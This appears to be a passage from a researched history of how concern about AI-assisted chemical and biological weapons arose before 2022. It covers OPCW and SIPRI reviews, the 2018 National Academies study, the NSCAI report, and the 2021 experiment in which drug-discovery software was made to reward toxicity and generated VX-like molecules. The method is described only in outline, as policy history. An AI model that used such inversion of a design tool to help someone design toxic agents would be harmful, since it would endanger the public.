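The three technologies could also reinforce one another. Robotic laboratories generate large amounts of data from which AI systems can learn. In April 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, gave two American companies a contract to improve biological engineering in this way. Cloud laboratories might let someone with a design but no equipment order the laboratory work remotely, though at the time they accepted only customers formally affiliated with a company or university.

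The paper's summary and conclusions both warned against exaggeration. It said that journalists, and to some extent academics, tended to overestimate or underestimate what the new technologies could do. Automation would simplify only some of the steps in making a weapon, and the expertise needed for the rest remained "significant". Part of that expertise was tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only with practice.

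That argument turned out to be more useful than the list of dangers, because it raises the question of whether an AI system can supply some of the missing skill. *Bio Plus X* does not discuss an AI that might coach a beginner, and the malicious actor it describes usually already has a laboratory and a good deal of training.

AI could also help authorities notice an outbreak sooner or work out whether a pathogen had been engineered. But Ralf Trapp, an independent consultant on chemical and biological weapons, said investigators would have trouble using such results. If nobody can explain how a system reached its conclusion, a government accused of an attack can dismiss it, and the UN Security Council might not accept it. This is also a problem for the OPCW's hopes, since Üzümcü had told its board in 2017 that its technical findings had to be "objective, accurate, and incontrovertible".

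### Ill-equipped institutions

The main conclusion of *Bio Plus X* was that existing rules and institutions were "ill-equipped" to deal comprehensively with these risks. This was partly because governments had assigned biological weapons, chemical weapons and exports to separate bodies. Each had its own membership and mandate, and they interacted much less than the technologies did. Officials often did not understand the technology well. Civilian companies were doing most of the development, so states had less control over it than they once had over strategic industries.

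Brockmann and colleagues also found that companies working on AI and genetics had begun to discuss common principles, though their main concerns seemed to be privacy and data security. Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to look into the social effects of their products, allegedly in part because they feared that governments would otherwise regulate them. The SIPRI researchers noticed no sign that companies were promoting biological weapons as a distraction from more ordinary harms, but they were not looking for one. They also left out OpenAI, then three years old, when they named the firms leading AI development.

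Most of their recommendations were about institutions. They wanted each government to set up a "Biology Plus X" working group across its ministries, the BWC to have a scientific advisory board like the OPCW's, and universities to teach all science students about research ethics, biosafety and the law. They also suggested that cloud laboratories keep lists of trusted customers and that drone makers program their products to stay out of conflict zones. They didn't recommend testing AI models or restricting access to them. Those measures now dominate AI policy, but they must have come from somewhere else, since the most thorough arms-control study of AI and biology of its time didn't include them.

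### Judging two technologies at once

If AI and biology were dangerous mainly in combination, officials needed a way to assess them together, but their existing methods were each built for a single field. The American dual-use rules of the time, for example, started from a list of agents and toxins, which was no help in judging software.

O'Brien and Nelson (2020) addressed this problem in *Assessing the Risks Posed by the Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, published in *Health Security*. They identified what a good assessment method would need, then applied three published frameworks to examples involving AI and biotechnology. Each framework had strengths and limitations, so they proposed a hybrid. They wanted one because uncertainties multiply when technologies merge, and a specialist in only one field is likely to miss some of the risk.

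Four years after that proposal, DiEuliis and colleagues found that frameworks for AI and the life sciences still differed widely in the risks they covered and in how well they could be used to weigh risks against benefits. Some had been written without real experts in computer science or in the biological data the models depend on.

O'Brien and Nelson had different backgrounds from the OPCW's chemists. According to *Bio*, a profile from NCMBC, a North Carolina organisation that connects businesses with military customers, O'Brien worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative before studying the biosecurity implications of AI with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Nelson was at the same institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded to study threats to humanity's future, including advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, which also paid for Sandbrink's doctorate, was one of the institute's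 largest donors. Nelson later moved to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. There Nelson and Rose, in *Report launch*, made much the same point as SIPRI, that without careful study people might overstate the threat from AI and biology or fail to recognise it.

Other academics approached the subject from health and computer security. *Converging and emerging threats to health security*, a paper from November 2017, linked synthetic biology, data science and advanced computing to new kinds of biological weapon. *Cyberbiosecurity*, from June 2019, treated AI in biotechnology as a source of new threats, starting with the privacy and storage of information.

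### Dates, money and expertise

The OPCW board's review of April 2018 is the earliest of these texts to connect AI by name with making a weapon. SIPRI's 1987 book *Arms and Artificial Intelligence* was, according to its subtitle, about applications of advanced computing in weapons and arms control, and the 2017 agenda item was about inspection. DeepMind and OpenAI existed by the time of the review, but Anthropic did not, and Dario Amodei gave his warning to the Senate five years later.

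No AI company commissioned any of this work. The OPCW board reviews science because the treaty requires it to advise the Director-General, and the Swiss government set up the Spiez workshops. The arms-control specialists involved had their own interest, though a different one from the interest critics attribute to AI companies. Such specialists tend to conclude that arms control needs strengthening, and several experts had been asking for a BWC science board well before SIPRI recommended one, citing AI, robots and 3D printers.

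Most of the money for this work was public. The European Union paid for four of the workshops behind the OPCW review, including one on emerging technologies in Rio de Janeiro. Among the arms-control bodies' publications, *Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences* (2020), by the Johns Hopkins and UN researchers Warmbrod, Revill and Connell, comes closest to an exception. It came from a UN programme funded by four European governments and Microsoft, which had by then invested in OpenAI. O'Brien and Nelson's institute relied on Open Philanthropy, so their article is better evidence that the concern had reached the researchers around Open Philanthropy by 2020 than that it arose outside that group.

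The OPCW's advisers knew chemistry and weapons inspection, and they did not get that knowledge from AI companies. *Bio Plus X* is less independent on AI than it looks, because its passage on AI and biological weapons relies almost entirely on the National Academies study and a few short papers by Eleonore Pauwels and her co-authors at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. Pauwels also wrote one of SIPRI's three briefing papers, and *Cyberbiosecurity* cites her too, so several publications that seem to agree were partly repeating the same few people.

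### Did anyone act on it?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that it amounts to very little, and that nobody would remember the sentence in the OPCW's 2018 review if AI had stalled in 2019. That review and the Spiez workshops were exercises in horizon scanning, the practice of listing developments that might matter one day, and adding an item to such a list takes almost no effort. The board's 2012 review had said in similar terms that nanotechnology might help someone develop new toxic chemicals, though it rated the risk as low. No government went on to treat nanotechnology as a catastrophic danger.

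The sceptic is right about most of the immediate effects. The OPCW board asked states only to keep watching AI. SIPRI's complaint about institutions that look at one technology at a time still applied in May 2026, when *Toward relational biosecurity* described existing safeguards as organised largely around known agents, materials and individual technologies. People in arms control had thought of the danger, but this early work does not show that they considered it urgent, and the OPCW board evidently did not.

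The documents did circulate, however. In August 2018 the BWC's small staff distributed the OPCW review to the experts meeting to discuss science and the convention, as Brockmann and colleagues record in a footnote. Members of both treaties thus received a warning about AI and toxic chemicals within four months, with no AI company involved. The OPCW continued to work on AI in the following years. The Spiez workshops had the most lasting effect. Before the 2021 meeting, the organisers asked a small American drug-discovery firm to speak about how someone might misuse its software, and the firm ran the toxin-generation experiment to have an answer.

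## National-security reviews, 2016–2022

Arms-control bodies can advise governments but rarely have money to act on their own advice. Defence departments and intelligence agencies have that money, so a concern raised in one of their reviews can lead to a funded programme.

In February 2016 James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, gave Congress his annual threat assessment, which listed genome editing, the precise alteration of an organism's DNA, under weapons of mass destruction. He discussed AI separately. He expected it to make computer systems more vulnerable, improve foreign weapons and put people out of work, but he did not connect it with biology. Two groups of government science advisers also warned that year that biotechnology posed a new and serious threat. Sceptics such as Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of biological weapons, had already argued that an attacker could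 do as much harm more easily with a natural pathogen.

### The Pentagon's question

In 2016 the US Department of Defense's chemical and biological defence programme asked the National Academies to study the problem. The National Academies' description of the task is about disease-causing agents and toxins, not computers. The Academies' *Proceedings of a Workshop*, from a follow-up meeting, records that the department asked what the concerns were, when they might become real, and what anyone could do about them.

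Committee members presented the National Academies' report *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* to the public on 19 June 2018 (Denton 2018, *NASEM Report*). Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan chaired the 13-member committee, drawn mostly from universities and government bodies. Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to living things. Its practitioners design a change to an organism, build it, test it, and use the result to improve the next design.

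The committee had no access to secret intelligence about who might want to attack, so it avoided the words "threat" and "risk" for its findings and assessed levels of "concern". It did so under four headings:

- **Usability of the technology:** how easy the methods are, how fast they are improving, what still blocks them, and whether other technologies strengthen them.
- **Usability as a weapon:** whether someone could produce and deliver the agent, how many people it might harm, and how predictable the results would be.
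- **Requirements of actors:** the expertise, resources and size of organisation an attacker would need.
- **Potential for mitigation:** how well the authorities could prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it and limit the harm.

The committee discussed 12 possible misuses under each factor, rated its concern from low to high, and then ranked all 12 by judgement, without numerical scores or weights for the factors. Re-creating a known virus, for example, rated high on the first factor because the methods were widely available. Creating an entirely new pathogen rated low on that factor because biologists did not know enough to design one, but fairly high on the last factor because existing treatments might not work.

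| Relative concern in 2018 | Possible misuse of synthetic biology |
|---|---|
| Highest | Re-creating known viruses; making existing bacteria more dangerous; using microbes to produce harmful chemicals inside the body |
| Moderate to high | Making existing viruses more dangerous; producing toxins through natural biological pathways |
| Moderate | Producing toxins through newly designed pathways; altering people's microbes, immune systems or genes |
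| Lower | Re-creating known bacteria; creating new pathogens |
| Lowest | Spreading harmful genes through human reproduction |

The design of new pathogens, which later became a leading worry about AI, is near the bottom of the committee's ranking. It was held back by a shortage of design knowledge, some of which a good biological design tool might supply. The committee warned that some misuses that seemed implausible in 2018 could become achievable once a barrier fell, and it listed the advances that the Defense Department should watch for. The misuses at the top relied on knowledge and methods that many people could already get, so AI would make less difference there unless it helped less skilled people use them.

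The committee's ranking did not consider whether an attacker would prefer synthetic biology to an older method, such as stealing a culture from a laboratory, so it left Vogel's objection largely unanswered. This weakness matters for later arguments about AI, and later studies of uplift try to make that kind of comparison.

### Computers in the 2018 study

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data, comes up in several chapters, but never as a threat in its own right. One chapter describes five outside technologies that might help someone turn an organism into a weapon: gene therapy, nanotechnology, automation, 3D printing and health data. It discusses machine learning as part of both automation and health data.

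The committee expected computers to help most with design. Biologists still had to make and test many versions of an organism to find one that worked. The committee thought software that learned from their successes and failures "should greatly improve" future designs. It also foresaw programs that would let a biologist state a goal and receive a blueprint without knowing the DNA sequence required. According to an appendix, automated design makes decisions that otherwise require a high level of expertise, and such programs could eventually remove human designers from the process.

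In this study, which the Pentagon paid for, the committee clearly stated that software might replace some of an expert's knowledge. The study came out two months after the OPCW's advisers wrote their sentence on AI and toxic chemicals, and it explains the mechanism much more fully. But the committee pictured the user as a synthetic biologist with a laboratory, and its discussion of machine learning includes nothing like a chatbot that answers a beginner's questions.

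The committee also cautioned that someone would still have to build and test the designs, and that success in a computer simulation did not guarantee success in people. Machine learning was further limited by its need for large amounts of correctly labelled data. This limit applied to genetically targeted weapons, an idea that SIPRI's researchers took up from this study. Scientists knew of more than five million common points of difference in human DNA, and the committee noted that even thousands of well-kept patient records might not show which of these differences caused a disease.

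The committee also suggested using computers for defence, by writing rules into design software to make certain genetic designs difficult or impossible, and by training programs to recognise patterns of suspicious work. It doubted that either would be enough, and rated the opportunities for such safeguards low or medium. There were few real examples of malicious activity to train the programs on, users might tamper with the software, and a determined person could skip the design tools and rely on trial and error.

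The 2018 study included the idea of limiting what software will design for its user. AI companies now train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests on a similar principle, though there is no evidence that they took it from this study. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, announced the National Academies' first full report on AI and biological misuse.

### A commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) and told it to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence and security. The preface to NSCAI's *Final Report* lists the topics the law required it to cover, including competition with other countries, investment, military risks, ethics and data. Biological weapons are not on the list, so the commissioners or their staff must have added the subject themselves.

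The final report came out in March 2021. Its opening chapter, summarised in NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, lists five threats: AI-made propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and "AI-enabled biotechnology".

In a very short passage on weapons, the commissioners recalled Covid-19 and wrote that AI might enable someone to engineer a pathogen to be lethal or to target a genetic profile, which they called "the ultimate range and reach weapon". The summary doesn't footnote the claim or explain how such a weapon would work or who could make it. Three years earlier, the National Academies committee had placed new pathogens near the bottom of its ranking and treated genetic targeting as difficult and uncertain. An official who read only the commission's version would have been much more alarmed and had little to act on.

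The recommendations hardly deal with that danger. The commissioners wanted security agencies to give biology more attention and the government to widen its National Biodefense Strategy. Their examples of what to add were human enhancement, malicious use of genetic data, and the advantages rival countries might gain from biotechnology, but not AI-designed pathogens. They also wanted officials to warn the public about BGI, a Chinese genetics company. By comparison, they proposed a task force with a 24-hour operations centre to deal with propaganda, and dedicated testing teams to deal with attacks against AI systems.

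The NSCAI commissioners mostly considered dangers other than AI helping someone build a weapon. Their *Draft Final Report* (2021) calls AI the "quintessential" dual-use technology in its introduction, meaning that both soldiers and civilians could use it. The introduction names faked videos, malicious software and cheap drones as dangers. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* reported that the commission wanted a ban on nuclear launches triggered by AI, which concerns control of an existing arsenal rather than help with building a bomb.

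### The commissioners

Congress and the executive branch nominated 15 commissioners to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. NSCAI's *Final Report* also lists four serving technology executives: Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google. They and Schmidt made up a third of the commission. ITPro pointed out that no privacy or civil-rights group had a seat.

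The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was not independent of the technology industry. It recommended $40 billion in federal spending on AI, and several of its members worked for firms that would have competed for the money. Eric Schmidt, its chair, defended the recommendations as a distillation of advice from "hundreds and hundreds of experts", VentureBeat reported. The commission held five public sessions and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, but those members still had a financial interest in what it recommended.

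The commission can be called independent of today's AI companies only because of timing, and the gaps were short. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a commissioner, and Anthropic was only just starting when the final report appeared. But the commission had ties to AI companies through Google, which owned DeepMind, and Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Schmidt invested in Anthropic in May 2021, two months after the report came out, and Google and Amazon later became large investors in Anthropic.

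The content of the advice is better evidence. The commission's passage on biology would do little to distract from everyday harms or hold back competitors, the motives that critics attribute to AI companies. It sits beside long discussions of propaganda and the misuse of personal data, which are everyday harms, and its recommendations would not have restricted any AI model. The technology firms did stand to gain from a race with China, and the biology passage soon turns to China. Commercial interest may well have shaped how the commissioners presented the danger, but it explains less well why they mentioned engineered pathogens at all.

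The commissioners had other possible sources for the idea. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked at the Center for Biosecurity, the forerunner of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had also directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, which was funding better ways to screen DNA orders and detect engineered organisms. He then founded a think tank at Georgetown University with money from Open Philanthropy. The commission therefore did not need a technology executive to suggest the sentence on pathogens, though this does not prove that Matheny drafted it.

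Three outside organisations concerned with the risks of AI also sent a joint submission to a government body in September 2020. *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. People worried about AI and catastrophe could therefore reach the government without going through a company, although some of them shared funders.

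### Where AI and weapons stayed apart

The British government published its Integrated Review of security, defence and foreign policy in the same month as the American commission's report. The review forecast that a terrorist group would probably carry out a successful CBRN attack by 2030. It discussed AI mainly as a field in which Britain should lead and as a source of military strength, and did not give it as a reason for the forecast. It came closest to connecting AI with such weapons in a passage on nuclear policy. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against most states that have none, but the review reserved the right to reconsider if chemical or biological weapons, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", made it necessary. That phrase does not name AI, and is much like the clause on future weapons in the UN definition of 1948.

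Six months later, Britain's national AI strategy said that the government took seriously the long-term risk of a very capable AI system whose aims did not match human aims. Britain's published AI policy therefore covered loss of control before it covered the risk of AI helping people make biological weapons.

American intelligence analysts also treated the subjects separately. In March 2021, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* listed "runaway AI" and engineered pandemics side by side as threats to human survival. The list does not suggest that one might contribute to the other. It is, however, an exception to Kayser-Bril's observation that official documents of 2021 did not count the collapse of society among the risks of AI.

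In *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021), published that January, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded panel of former officials, proposed spending up to about $10 billion a year to end the era of pandemics by 2030. AI was not among the 15 technologies it chose to develop. The commission added AI as a sixteenth in July 2026, in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), which cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had an advanced AI model.

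The White House issued a new National Biodefense Strategy on 18 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Its best-known targets are deadlines, such as having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a dangerous new pathogen. None of its five main goals is about AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had asked for a revised strategy, but after Covid-19 the government would almost certainly have written one anyway.

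### What the reviews changed

Of these reviews, the National Academies study is the most specific about how a person might misuse biology, and the AI commission's report links AI to a weapon most directly. Neither led any government to restrict an AI model before the end of 2022.

The National Academies study had more effect on biosecurity. It advised the government to find something better than lists of dangerous agents, and American policy eventually dropped the lists. It is hard to say how much the study contributed to this change, because the same people kept making the argument. DiEuliis, whose 2022 article criticised list-based rules, had sat on the study's committee. She later wrote the 2024 review of the study's framework with Imperiale, the committee's chair, and Kavita Berger, who had spoken at one of its meetings. They judge that the framework probably still works for conventional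 biological agents but may be of limited use for technologies that threaten the economy or wider national security. They also link a 2020 National Academies study of the biotechnology industry to President Biden's 2022 order on biotechnology, which called for security measures but left the details for later.

The 2018 study does well on most of the tests of independence. The Pentagon requested and funded it, and no committee member came from an AI company. One member, Patrick Boyle, worked for the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks, and the National Academies disclosed his conflict of interest. The committee rated several of the most frightening ideas as remote, although a defence programme has its own reasons to welcome a long list of threats. Four of the speakers it invited came from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Anthropic later sought out the firm's existing expertise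 and worked with it on testing models in 2023.

NSCAI was only partly independent of the technology industry. Congress ordered its work and taxpayers paid for it, but Google's former chief executive led the commission, and technology executives whose employers had a stake in the result supplied much of the expertise. The commission also had the best route into law of any body discussed so far, since Congress had put some of its earlier recommendations into the defence act for 2021. Its work is the clearest case before 2022 of a warning about AI and engineered pathogens reaching senior American officials.

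Officials who worked on disease and biological weapons wrote the 2022 biodefence strategy. The 2024 dual-use policy is partly based on it, so these officials had their own way to shape a government rule. But AI was not among the strategy's main goals in October 2022, and ChatGPT had been public for about 17 months by the time AI appeared in the dual-use policy.

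## The toxin-generation experiment of 2021–2022 and its effects

Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how someone might misuse AI drug-discovery software. The private firm, based in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses AI to look for treatments for rare and neglected diseases. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* dates the invitation to 2020, but the firm's chief executive, Sean Ekins, puts it in 2021. The preparation seems to have been hurried. On 27 August 2021, about two weeks before the closed online meeting, Ekins emailed his colleague Fabio Urbina to ask for examples of misuse and suggested trying the nerve agent VX. Ekins showed the email to a US homeland-security seminar in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (2024).

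The firm's software proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally a molecule gains points for a predicted medical effect and loses points for predicted toxicity. For the talk, the team made the software reward predicted toxicity, steered it towards molecules like VX and left it running overnight. In under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that scored within their chosen threshold. These included VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which had been in the training data. The software also rated many of the new molecules as more toxic than the known agents. Urbina told Chemistry World that he and his colleagues had the idea within five minutes of discussing the invitation.

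After the meeting, the two men joined Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist at King's College London who studies biological threats, and Cédric Invernizzi, an arms-control specialist at Spiez. Ekins and Lentzos discussed the work at a public event on 19 January 2022, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The four published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that March. Ekins recalls in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, that Spiez approved the text before they submitted it. The authors had already left out technical details, and the editor and reviewers removed more. The journal then accidentally released the article before telling them.

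### What the experiment did not test

The team made none of the molecules and did not assess how easy they would be to make. The toxicity figures were predictions that nobody checked by measurement. The number 40,000 also depends on where the team set its threshold, and a stricter threshold would have produced a lower number.

Urbina accepted that some of the predictions must be wrong. He argued that the known weapons among the results showed that the software was searching in the right area, and that there was a real possibility that something on the list was more potent than VX. The argument from known weapons is reasonable, though the team had told the software to look for molecules like VX, so finding VX is not very surprising. The claim about greater potency is a guess that nobody can ethically test. Ekins and Urbina were uncomfortable enough with the results that they chose not to narrow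 down the list. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop.

According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review of AI in cancer-drug research, the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design system towards harm, but left open whether any particular molecule is poisonous. The ease of redirecting the system is a hazard even if a given molecule turns out to be harmless.

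"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" suggested that going from a design to an actual chemical might not be a very big step, because many companies make chemicals to order and few rules govern them. That may be true of the chemical industry, but the experiment did not test it. The paper also warned that software might help people get around official lists of controlled chemicals, but Ekins told the 2024 seminar that the molecules in this experiment all fell within the Chemical Weapons Convention's existing lists.

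The experiment also could not show whether a beginner could do the same. The researchers had spent years building models of toxicity and used their own commercial software. They acknowledged that making a harmful substance still took some knowledge of chemistry or toxicology, but argued that machine learning greatly lowered the technical threshold, a claim that only a study of uplift could test.

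### Chemists' objections

Some critics thought the result was obvious. Von Csefalvay (2022) gave the fullest reply in *A different shade of grey*, writing that anyone who had worked on computational drug design already knew that software built to avoid toxicity could be made to seek it. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the drug-discovery field's shock surprised him more than the finding did. He thought reversing the goal was a natural way to look for weaknesses and that the firm should have tried it earlier.

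Others doubted that the experiment mattered. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist and blogger, pointed out that an attacker did not need a new compound when sarin and VX already existed, as The Japan Times (2022) reported. Jeffrey Kovac of the University of Tennessee said that good chemists had long designed new molecules, and that it was unclear whether anything more toxic than existing weapons would make a real difference. Von Csefalvay added that toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs, and that no model could reliably judge whether a chemical was practical to make in quantity. Drug companies know this problem well, since many promising designs fail later on.

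Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, objected that in past weapons programmes, things that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought it might be premature to regulate the software before someone had shown that it made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University partly disagreed, because a tool that produces so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons project.

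Ekins and Urbina replied that they saw the work as a first step in drawing attention to misuse and did not want to portray the technology as bad. They and their co-authors wrote about the subject again that July in *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), a letter to the same journal, and in later articles that recommended ways to prevent misuse. Ekins has since had doubts of his own, and in later slides he asks whether the work should have been published at all and whether people might use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

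The critics have the stronger argument about weapons. A terrorist group that could make a new nerve agent could probably make a known one, and a government with a chemical weapons programme has had access to this kind of software for years. But the critics' first objection supports the authors' other claim, that their profession had not been paying attention. If the danger was obvious, it is odd that a firm with models of toxicity and a project on nerve agents had never considered it, yet the authors wrote that the thought "had never previously struck us".

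### How the story changed in the press

Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press covered the paper on 15 March 2022. Tech Brew (2022) covered it three days later and noted that the firm had not made any of the compounds. According to Ekins, *The Economist*, the *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC also took an interest. In September, the American radio programme Radiolab told the story in *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (Nasser, 2022). The title is inaccurate, since the experiment produced no recipes.

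In Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, Chris Bassil complained about doomsday headlines and noted that the practical difficulties that had kept AI from producing miracle drugs would also make it hard to produce miracle poisons.

Some accounts got more than the tone wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2022), Paul Rosenzweig, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, introduced the experiment to readers interested in national security. He wrote that the developers had started from scratch and simply pointed the system towards lethal compounds, but he left out that they had aimed it at VX. He conceded that making a new chemical is not trivial, then argued that turning a design into a substance should be no harder for poisons than for medicines, a claim for which the experiment provided no evidence.

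*Foundations of Evil*, a piece in an AI newsletter, used the experiment to illustrate the fear that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, would help people produce weapons of mass destruction. It said researchers had shown how to use an existing system "to make chemical weapons". The firm had made no weapons, and its software was a specialised design tool for chemists, but the piece treated the experiment as evidence about chatbots too.

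### Briefings to officials

Officials responded quickly. In March 2022, the month of publication, the authors briefed the White House science office (OSTP), and Ekins's slides also list the National Security Council. This was eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well over a year before the 2023 executive order on AI. Lentzos told Scientific American that the research could be a useful "springboard for policy development".

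In June Ekins also spoke by invitation to export-control officials of the Australia Group in Paris. In August the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, invited him to present. He also reports that the FBI telephoned him and that he traveled to Brazil in 2023 on behalf of the State Department.

The evidence that officials listened is stronger than the evidence that they changed a rule. The best candidate for such a change is the passage on computational models in the 2024 US dual-use policy, which OSTP wrote two years after hearing the briefing. Ekins's later slides closely resemble the policy's advice: oversee computational research that could produce dual-use models, ask whether the work should happen at all, and plan how to share the data. But those slides appear to date from 2025, so he may have taken the wording from the policy.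 The policy also probably would not have covered his own experiment, because the dual-use rules are about biological agents and toxins, and VX is a synthetic chemical.

The experiment more clearly influenced what specialists wrote. The drug-discovery algorithm that DiEuliis gave as an example in May 2022 is almost certainly the one in this experiment, so her article is less of a separate discovery than its date suggests. Researchers who connected language models to chemistry software cited the experiment in 2024, as did a group that studied how to set up ethics boards at AI companies.

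In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2022), Sam Weiss Evans argued that the warning had depended on luck, because the developers happened to be invited to a security conference after they had already built the product. He also faulted the American dual-use rules for overlooking areas where AI and biology met. He addressed his advice to a new commission on biotechnology, which Congress had modelled on the AI commission of 2018 to 2021.

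The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also lists the experiment in its database of AI incidents, under the title *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022). The summary is AI-generated, and the OECD says it does not represent the organisation's official views, so it is not a government's judgement.

### The OPCW from 2022 to 2026

On 16 and 17 June 2022, the OPCW held a workshop on AI-assisted chemistry in The Hague with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, which sets chemists' standards and names. Ekins was the first invited speaker. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) lists 30 participants, including 16 members of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. The board members therefore heard about the experiment from Ekins, who had commissioned it, before they wrote their next five-yearly review.

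The other speakers mostly discussed ordinary uses of AI, including crop protection and reactors that adjust themselves. Richard Bourne of the University of Leeds asked whether someone might use automated cycles of designing, making and testing chemicals for weapons research. Connor Coley of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who builds software for designing molecules, said that the dual-use concern was obvious but "should not be overblown". He reminded the meeting that a predicted property is only a prediction, and that software for planning how to make chemicals was much less reliable for nerve agents than for typical medicines. Participants concluded that chemists should concentrate on AI's positive uses, while training scientists to recognise misuse and perhaps tightening security around the software.

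According to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of an expert working group, the June workshop carried out the board's 2018 recommendation to keep assessing AI. Although the workshop came soon after the March paper, the paper probably influenced its programme more than the decision to hold it.

In February 2023, the board advised the OPCW to "closely monitor" AI-assisted chemistry and to consider its opportunities as well as its risks. This was somewhat firmer than the 2018 advice. The Director-General replied that the spread of AI had been particularly striking, an observation many people could have made by then, since ChatGPT had been public for almost three months.

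The OPCW did much more on AI from 2024. In April that year the Director-General brought ten outside experts to The Hague for two days. AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental group concerned with existential risk, names IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among those involved. In June he spoke at a German government conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and in July he announced a temporary working group on AI. Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat in October, with 190 participants from 46 member states. OPCW (2025) records an emphasis there on making the benefits of AI available to every region and helping developing countries use it to carry out the treaty.

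The working group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the Scientific Advisory Board, universities, and the chemical and technology industries. It worked throughout 2025 and met in The Hague and Shanghai. The European Union and the United States paid for its activities, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. Its terms of reference covered both misuse and which AI tools were mature enough for the OPCW to adopt.

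Half of the 16 recommendations in the March 2026 report concern the OPCW's own use of AI, from processing governments' declarations to training inspectors with simulations. On misuse, the group wanted staff to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with particular attention to those that do not check who their users are, and to encourage these companies to adopt safeguards. It also wanted the OPCW to identify warning signs of misuse that national authorities could recognise, and to build ties with AI developers and scientific journals. The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so companies' cooperation would be voluntary.

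The working group cites the 2022 experiment once, to illustrate that some AI models reduce the expertise people need to explore hazardous chemicals. That claim goes further than what the experiment showed, since experts ran it. The group also proposes that the OPCW consider using AI to map chemicals related to known weapons, so that it can find threats missing from the treaty's lists. This would be close to what the firm did, but for defensive purposes and presumably with better security.

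The OPCW report also describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its concern that general-purpose models may make it easier to design chemical weapons. By 2026 the treaty's experts and the companies were reading each other's work, so the report is not a wholly independent source of concern. The 2022 workshop is better evidence that concern arose outside the companies. Its only speaker from a large technology firm, Marwin Segler of Microsoft, talked about planning chemical synthesis and said that chemists' expertise would still be necessary.

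The subject has since become routine at the OPCW. In June 2026 its annual workshop in Seoul on the peaceful uses of chemistry took AI as its theme for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026).

### Had nobody thought of it before?

"Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" said that scientists had not previously had much public discussion of how someone might misuse AI that designs molecules. If that was right, this concern would date from September 2021, after OpenAI and DeepMind were founded and a few months after Anthropic was.

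The claim is credible as a description of their own field. Urbina told Chemistry World that he and his colleagues had looked for guidelines on the ethical use of machine learning in chemistry and found none. He had never seen a paper on generating toxic molecules that discussed misuse. The reaction among drug developers suggests that many were equally unprepared.

People outside drug discovery had identified related risks before the experiment. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had raised the dual-use potential of AI in chemistry in its 2018 review. In *The Japan Times*, the science journalist Lisa Jarvis recalls that researchers at Northwestern University had shown a decade earlier that an algorithm could suggest alternative ways to make known chemical weapons. Hendrix points to a December 2020 article by Lentzos, a co-author of the paper on the experiment, about how new technology might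 create biological weapons that target particular groups or individuals.

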